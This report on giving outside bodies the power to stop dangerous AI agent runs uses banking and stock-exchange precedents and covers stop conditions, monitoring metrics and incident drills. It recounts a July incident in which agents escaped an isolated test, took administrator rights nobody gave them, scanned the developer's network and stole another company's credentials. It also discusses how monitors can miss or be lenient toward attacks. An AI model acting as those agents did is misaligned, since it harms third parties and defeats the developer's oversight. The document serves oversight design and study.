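The European Commission has the clearest power to restrict a general-purpose model. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may then open a structured dialogue under the Act, in which the company can offer commitments for the Commission to make binding. After that, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15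 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities in the EU can also order a company to correct or withdraw an AI system that presents a risk. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply.

These powers are considerable, but they are designed for products. The Commission's strongest order is to take a model off the European market, which would not have stopped the July runs because they were tests inside a company in California.

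No US federal AI law gives an agency the job of halting a dangerous run. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law includes no procedure for an emergency stop. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so if somebody brings a suitable case with evidence. On the weekend of 11 July, nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face had that evidence, and neither company yet knew whose agents were involved.

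The UK AI Security Institute has expertise but no legal power over models, so it cannot order a company to stop using one. Companies can also refuse to let it test their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

### The comparison with bank examiners

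Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Federal regulators assign examiners to the largest US banks year-round. The law entitles these examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs, including its loans, internal emails and board papers, and obstructing them can be a crime.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank examiners because examiners work for the government, while METR stays only as long as Anthropic lets it. The essay overstates examiners' power when it says they will send bank employees to prison, since they can only refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. But its main point is right, because a bank can't dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes.

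Examiners don't usually give orders on the spot either. They write up problems for the bank to fix, and the agency they work for can follow up with a formal order. If the bank contests it, the agency has to hold a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days after serving notice. In urgent cases, the agency can issue a temporary order before any hearing. That order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has 10 days to ask a court to set it aside.

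The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows that regulators can close a bank quickly after being slow to make it fix known problems. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday, and regulators closed the bank that morning. Examiners had been reporting problems there for well over a year. In its own review, the Federal Reserve found that 31 of their findings were still open when the bank failed, and that supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

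The supervisors had far more authority than any AI evaluator has, and still used it late. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position on 27 June. An outside body's right to order a stop is of little use without a rule about when it must do so.

METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examination reports are confidential by law. This makes an evaluator like METR more useful to the public than a bank examiner, but less useful during an incident.

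### How stock exchanges stop runaway programs

Stock markets are a better model for stopping agents, because trading programs can also do enormous damage before anyone reads an alert. US markets split the job of stopping them among brokers, exchanges and regulators, and regulators act the most slowly.

Since 2011, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes in price or size. The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC doesn't see orders before they go out. Brokers send their trading records to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, and regulators can then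 review them thoroughly.

Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all US stocks stops for 15 minutes, unless the trading day is nearly over. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and no official had to decide during a panic whether to halt it.

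The broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 because it lacked checks to stop faulty orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight's staff had installed new software on seven of its eight servers before the market opened on 1 August. The eighth still contained old code, which the new settings switched on by accident. That code kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

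That is an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $300 million in the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows for ruling out a false alarm.

Knight also had warnings before trading began, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty code. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the trouble started, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers too. The unwanted trades built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit that no program enforced. Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year, and Knight paid $12 million for breaking it.

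An outside observer with a perfect live feed could have called Knight within a few minutes, but the call would have reached the same staff who were making the problem worse. An automatic block at the account's limit would have stopped the trades almost immediately. For the fastest harms, an outsider can help most by making sure beforehand that such a block exists and works.

But a 7% fall in an index is easy to measure. Nobody has an equivalent number for how dangerous an agent's behavior has become, so any automatic rule for agents has to rely on cruder signs.

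### Can an evaluator that needs goodwill be a real check?

Gyges argues that METR isn't independent of Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers much the same as taking cash. Some of METR's money also came through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges adds that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to keep track of a company with thousands.

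Others distrust evaluators for political reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, noting that Anthropic made its proposal while it was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

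The same doubts apply to some of OpenAI's evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

METR has answered part of this criticism by denying that it is an auditor or provides formal oversight, so the comparison with bank supervisors is Amodei's. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one source of support. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold also suggests that friendly relations haven't stopped it from speaking out.

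Anthropic replies that it wants governments to require all leading developers to have embedded evaluators. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. It is talking to several more organisations about taking part, including Hugging Face, which would have good reason to be strict. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help develop them.

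Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even a fully independent evaluator with a large staff would face these problems.

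Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement matters more for stopping an agent than the money and friendships do. An evaluator might publish a critical report once or twice a year and keep its access. But if it demanded that the company halt an expensive run and turned out to be wrong, it would have to worry about losing that access by the following month. It could easily start to wait for better evidence, which is dangerous when the whole incident may last a weekend.

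Financial auditing rules suggest a partial remedy that needs no new government agency. A US public company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. Under a similar rule for embedded evaluators, a developer could still remove them, but doing so after an argument about a stop would be embarrassing.

### Why outsiders might not want the power

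Most stops would be mistakes if an outside body acted on every alert. In the earlier example of a million runs a day, fewer than one alert in 100 was a real incident. Ending a short coding task by mistake costs little, but a training run is another matter. Suppose it uses 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each:

*100,000 × $2 × 24 hours = $4.8 million a day*

If METR had to pay for wrongful halts at that rate, its $71 million in new funding would cover less than 15 days. The developer would also lose time to its competitors, and it might value that time more than the computing power. Stopping an agent can itself be dangerous, for example if it is halfway through repairing a hospital's database.

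Governments protect their own supervisors from most of this risk. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a shareholder sued the US government for $100 million, claiming that federal regulators had mismanaged a savings bank they supervised. The Supreme Court held that the law protects regulators' policy judgments from such claims, even when the regulators become involved in a bank's daily business. Courts have given stock exchanges similar protection when they act as regulators. A nonprofit evaluator lacks this protection, so it would need insurance or a promise from the developer not to sue.

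The outside body might also be liable for failing to order a stop. American courts can hold someone who takes on the job of protecting others liable for doing it carelessly. If an evaluator had the power to halt the July agents, saw the stolen credentials and decided to wait, Hugging Face would probably consider suing it. A developer's promise not to sue would not protect the evaluator from a claim by the victim.

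Finally, developers might rely too much on the outside evaluators. On 27 June a responder who was unsure about the network scan could have told colleagues that the evaluators had seen the same alert and not objected. The evaluators might also assume that OpenAI's staff understood their own test. Rule 15c3-5 avoids some of this by making the broker control its own checks, so that it can't blame a supplier or a regulator for a missing one. An agreement with a developer could state that an evaluator's silence never counts as approval.

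### Stop conditions agreed in advance

A developer and an outside body can avoid many of these difficulties by agreeing beforehand on conditions under which a run pauses automatically. They can spend weeks negotiating the conditions because no incident is under way. During an incident, nobody has to find the right manager, and the outside body doesn't have to risk losing its access by requesting a pause that may prove unnecessary.

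The conditions have to be things that a program can recognise from the records. "The agent is behaving dangerously" won't work. Companies already have safety thresholds for what their models can do, but METR's review shows how much room those leave for judgment, since it could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one. The July attack suggests some simpler conditions:

| Condition for a pause | First met in the attack | Before the first theft | Who noticed at the time |
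| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent in an isolated test reaches the internet | 26 May | 45 days | An internal OpenAI team |
| An agent gains administrator rights that nobody gave it | 26 June | 2 weeks | Nobody; OpenAI found out in July |
| Agents scan the developer's own network | 27 June | 2 weeks | A security tool and on-call staff |
| An agent has another company's credentials | 10 July | 19 hours | Nobody |

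Good conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, and an automatic pause needs a sensor that detects the event. But none of these conditions requires anyone to understand what the agents were planning, and the first and third would have worked with information OpenAI had at the time.

The agreement must also specify who can restart the run, which may matter more than who can stop it. OpenAI's stop on 5 July achieved little because the evaluations resumed two days later. A restart rule could require the developer to write down what caused the pause and what it has changed. The outside body would then have to confirm that the explanation matches the records before the run could restart.

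The outside body's confirmation could have a time limit, so that the body can't block work indefinitely. If it hasn't agreed within 24 hours, for example, the board committee that the Accord calls for could overrule it in writing, and the outside body could publicly report that it was overruled. The company would keep the final decision, but a named group of directors would have to take responsibility for it.

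No list of conditions will cover everything, so there is a case for also letting the outside body put a single run on hold for one hour. The hold would lapse unless a senior person at the developer extended it. An hour is enough time to wake somebody with that authority, though not to investigate. On the figures above, a mistaken hold on the large training run would cost $200,000. The agreement could limit the number of holds per year and rule out claims for damages between the two parties. This power would resemble the banking regulators' temporary order, on a much smaller scale.

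Badly chosen conditions for a stop can do harm. On 4 January 2016, China introduced automatic halts in its stock markets, with a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5% and closure for the day after 7%. The limits were so tight that investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down faster. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the system. An AI developer whose runs kept pausing for trivial reasons would probably turn the pauses off too, so it makes sense to test each condition on old transcripts first and count how often it would have paused harmless work.

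A developer could also drop the conditions as soon as they became expensive, unless they had legal force. Existing law offers two ways to give them that force. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that wrote its stop conditions into that framework could still change them, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. In the EU, a company could offer stop conditions as commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make them binding. Neither route requires an official to understand an incident while it is happening, because the conditions would already have paused the run.

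## Testing whether the arrangement works

A developer can have capable monitors, staff on duty all weekend and a signed list of stop conditions, and still fail to stop most incidents. These parts work in sequence, so an incident gets through if any one of them fails. Judging the arrangement requires measuring how often each part works and testing all of them together.

### Four chances, multiplied

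The chance of stopping an incident in time is a product:

*coverage × catch rate × chance that a decision comes in time × chance that the stop works*

Each factor counts only the incidents that got through the step before it. For example, the third is the share of flagged incidents for which somebody orders a stop early enough to beat the point of no return. Suppose the four values are 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9:

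*0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.34*

The arrangement stops only about a third of incidents, even though three of the four values look good. Out of 100 incidents, 5 never reach the monitor, and it fails to flag another 19. Staff decide too late on 38, and the stop fails in about 4.

| Link | Value now | Incidents stopped if the link rises by 0.1 | Incidents stopped if the link is perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
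| Coverage | 0.95 | Not possible | 36% |
| Catch rate | 0.8 | 38% | 43% |
| Decision in time | 0.5 | 41% | 68% |
| Stop works | 0.9 | 38% | 38% |

An improvement of a given size helps most at the weakest step, which here is deciding whether to stop a run. That step may also be the easiest to improve. A developer can change a policy to let the engineer on night duty end a run, whereas raising a catch rate from 0.8 to 0.9 can take months of research. Setting the monitor to flag more activity might even make things worse, because extra false alarms slow down the people who have to decide.

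A blocking check improves the decision link most of all, because the action can't proceed until the check clears it. In simulated deployments, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a weak monitor that held actions for checking gave more safety than its best monitor that read them afterwards. This is unsurprising, because if an automatic block raises the third factor to 1, a monitor that catches only 60% of incidents stops 51% of them, against 34% in the example. However, AISI also found that reading afterwards is much cheaper. A block also helps only if the harm comes from an action that the check can recognise.

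### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the success rates of the links gives an exact overall rate if someone measures each link on the incidents that reach it. But a developer will probably take coverage from its logs, the catch rate from invented test cases and the decision times from its pager records. Multiplying figures from different sources assumes that the links are independent, and they often aren't.

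Coverage is probably the most misleading of the four. A developer measures it over all agent activity, but incidents can be concentrated in the part that no monitor reads. OpenAI's reported 99.9% coverage, for example, applied only to coding traffic, and its monitors read none of the July attack. If half of all incidents in the example began in the unmonitored 5% of activity, the arrangement would stop 18% of them instead of 34%.

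*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators check coverage of the activity that matters most, such as evaluation runs and agents with access to production systems or model weights. It suggests sending agent traffic through the live monitoring system to see whether a monitor reads it, and examining the rules that assign some traffic to weaker monitors. Coverage can also be incomplete within a run. In the investigation of the July attack, the transcripts lacked about 10% of agent activity because containers had reset or runs had ended early.

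The chance of catching an incident and the chance of deciding in time are also linked, because obvious incidents are easier both to flag and to judge. Suppose half of all incidents are obvious. The monitor flags all of these, and staff decide in time on 80%. It flags only 60% of the subtle ones, and staff decide in time on 20% of those. The averages across the two types are still 80% for flagging and 50% for timely decisions, but with the same coverage and stop rates as before, the arrangement now stops 39% of incidents instead of 34%. That figure combines 68% of the obvious incidents with only 10% of the subtle ones, so an outside body should ask for results by type of incident.

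Finally, one event can break several links at once. Hundreds of agents acting together could flood the reviewers with alerts and overload the service that is supposed to end the runs. Testing one agent at a time on quiet days would not reveal either problem.

### What companies publish about their monitoring

Outsiders can't calculate this product from public figures. GovAI looked at how OpenAI and Anthropic assess their own systems in its 2026 study of after-the-fact monitoring. Both companies use synthetic attacks, invented transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitor flags them.

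Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones reach a person. Later filters can discard some of them. If a monitor flags 80% of the attacks and the filters keep 70% of those, reviewers see only 56% of the attacks. Charnock and colleagues say that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% but acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages. It also sometimes updates its filters without measuring the effect on the catch rate.

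OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only blatant misbehavior, this result shows only that the monitor detects blatant misbehavior. OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a broader set of tests, which includes recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system.

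GovAI makes five recommendations, which fit the product fairly well:

| What GovAI asks companies to do | What it tells an outsider |
| --- | --- |
| Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment | Coverage, including where it is low |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review | The catch rate after all the filters |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Whether people recognise an incident when they see one |
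| Report the time lag between an attack and its detection | How much of the available time is gone before anyone can decide |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones | Whether the second and third figures mean anything |

The time lag before detection is the most important addition for anyone who wants to stop an incident. A company should report the share of attacks detected within ten minutes, an hour and a day, which would be much more useful than an average alone. If a monitor detects 90% of attacks in ten minutes and the rest after two days, the average lag is almost five hours, which isn't close to the actual lag for any attack.

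Detection is only part of the response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. It also proposes planting flaws throughout a company's agent activity, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and counting how many both the monitors and the staff miss. This measures coverage, monitoring and review together, without assuming that they fail independently.

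According to the same paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. At 200,000 runs a day, that would be fewer than 20 runs. A planted flaw therefore has to get through extensive automatic sorting before a person can notice it. A test that hands transcripts directly to reviewers skips this sorting, which would filter out most transcripts.

### Claims for an embedded evaluator to check

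An embedded evaluator can check figures that the public has to take on trust. In a November post from Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims about detection for evaluators to test. They include:

- **Coverage.** The developer has monitors in every setting where it uses its models internally.
- **Capability.** If a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it. This roughly means agents operating inside the company without its knowledge or permission.
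- **Trust.** The monitors are themselves trusted.

An evaluator can test coverage by checking records against a list of running jobs, and can test capability with planted cases. Trust is harder to test because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor could do well on planted cases and still be lenient in the cases that matter.

The post is about whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. It explicitly leaves out sandboxes, blocking and other ways of containing an agent. Apollo Research has tested blocking separately, in the pilot it describes in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026).

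The outside exercises so far have concentrated on the monitors. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account includes most of what they would want to know about coverage and accuracy, but no test of escalation and review. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a similar exercise found gaps at OpenAI in summer 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards.

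METR hasn't checked the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The article also reports the researchers' estimate that monitoring covered only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. With the other values in the example unchanged, that range would mean stopping 27% to 34% of incidents. The staff's response could make a bigger difference than coverage, and a drill is the most direct way to measure that response.

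### A drill from start to finish

An embedded evaluator and a manager at the developer can prepare a drill without telling the staff on duty. The outside body sets up a server that contains one worthless file and creates a password that works only there. The manager, acting as controller, then starts 20 runs in different parts of the company, some in evaluations and some in ordinary coding work.

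In each run, the agent follows a script in which it finds a password in a file it isn't supposed to open, then uses it two hours later to copy a worthless file. The drill imitates the theft and use of Hugging Face credentials without putting anything of value at risk. Unlike in a real incident, the moment after which it is too late to stop the agent is set in advance.

The clock starts at the first visible sign, which in this example comes at 02:10 on a Sunday:

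| Event | Time | Minutes since the first sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A run opens the file with the password | 02:10 | 0 |
| The monitor receives the entry | 02:12 | 2 |
| The monitor raises an alert | 02:15 | 5 |
| The engineer on call opens the transcript | 02:31 | 21 |
| A manager with the authority orders a stop | 02:50 | 40 |
| The first run ends | 02:58 | 48 |
| The last run ends and the password no longer works | 03:20 | 70 |
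| The script would have copied the file | 04:10 | 120 |

The developer passes this drill with 50 minutes to spare. The three lags from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* are 5, 16 and 49 minutes, so a faster monitor could have saved at most five minutes. The two delays to work on are the 19 minutes the engineer took to judge the transcript and get an order from a manager, and the 22 minutes between stopping the first run and stopping the last.

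The times should come from automatic records wherever possible, because people who have just been through an emergency don't reliably remember when they decided something. The harness can timestamp each entry, the paging system logs when someone opens an alert, and the order to stop is usually recorded in a message or command.

The evaluator then checks whether the stop worked. A dashboard showing 20 ended runs is weak evidence. It is better to try the password, look for further requests in the server's log and compare the ended runs with the independent list of running jobs. If nobody responds by 04:10, the script copies the file and ends, and the controller records a failure. The controller must also be ready to intervene if the staff begin to halt an expensive training run or warn an outside company. If the controller does intervene, the order still counts as a decision, but the test doesn't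 show whether that stop would have worked.

A script can't test a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, so some drills have to use a real AI agent instructed to act out an incident. The developer should keep transcripts of these drills out of its training data, or later models may learn what a drill looks like.

Blocking needs a separate test. If a gateway refuses the password at the first attempt, the drill may end before anyone has to decide anything, so a good block can hide a very slow response. The evaluator could run the drill once with the block working and once with it set only to record what it would have refused. In the first run, the server's log shows whether the block worked, since it records whether the request arrived. The second run tests the response, and is safe because the file is worthless.

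Drills should come at random times. A 40-hour office week covers only 24% of the week, so about three in four drills would fall outside office hours. Some drills should use unusual but permitted behavior that staff ought to leave alone, because otherwise a team that stops everything would get a perfect score.

A few drills give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If a developer passes 7 out of 20, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Narrowing that to five percentage points either way would take about 345 drills, and no company will wake its staff that often. Planted transcripts take much less effort, so an evaluator can use hundreds of them to measure the catch rate and keep the full drills for testing the human decision and the stop. Even a few full drills can reveal a missing phone number or a credential that nobody knows how to cancel.

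### How failures show up in the results

The separate times and records make it possible to tell apart failures that need different repairs. For example, an alert may be missing because the monitor never received the run, or because it read the run and found nothing wrong.

| Failure | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Part of the company has no monitoring | There is no alert, and the monitor has no record of the run |
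| The monitor misjudges the case | The monitor has the whole transcript but raised no flag |
| A later filter discards the flag | The flag is in the monitor's log but not in the reviewers' queue |
| Nobody opens the alerts | Alerts have no opening time, or staff close dozens within seconds |
| The person on duty can't order a stop | A long gap separates opening the transcript from the order |
| The stop reaches only some agents | The outside body's server keeps receiving requests after the reported stop |
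| The developer starts the clock at the alert | The first sign appears in the transcript long before the first time in the developer's report |
| Staff know that a drill is coming | They answer drills much faster than ordinary alerts |
| Test cases are easier than real ones | The monitor does much better on invented cases than on recorded incidents, or its score depends heavily on who wrote the cases |

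Overly easy test cases are the most difficult of these to rule out, because they make every other figure look better. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested one monitor on synthetic attacks generated in different ways. The monitor missed 0.2% of the successful attacks generated with one method and 23% of those generated with another. A developer that happened to use the first method could truthfully report that its monitor catches 99.8% of successful attacks in testing.

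AISI says that showing synthetic attacks represent what would happen in real use is a difficult, unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, an outside body could write its own test cases in several ways and publish the worst result along with the average. Recorded incidents are a useful supplement, but they have the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with its employees, because they include only what somebody noticed.

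Good test results also go out of date, because developers keep changing their models, monitors and filters. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor once a year to check that they comply with it, but yearly checks are far too infrequent to keep test results current. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a public report at least every quarter. A developer could rerun the planted transcripts automatically after every change to a monitor or filter, as programmers do with tests of their code. It could also hold a full drill whenever it starts using a new model or changes who is on call.
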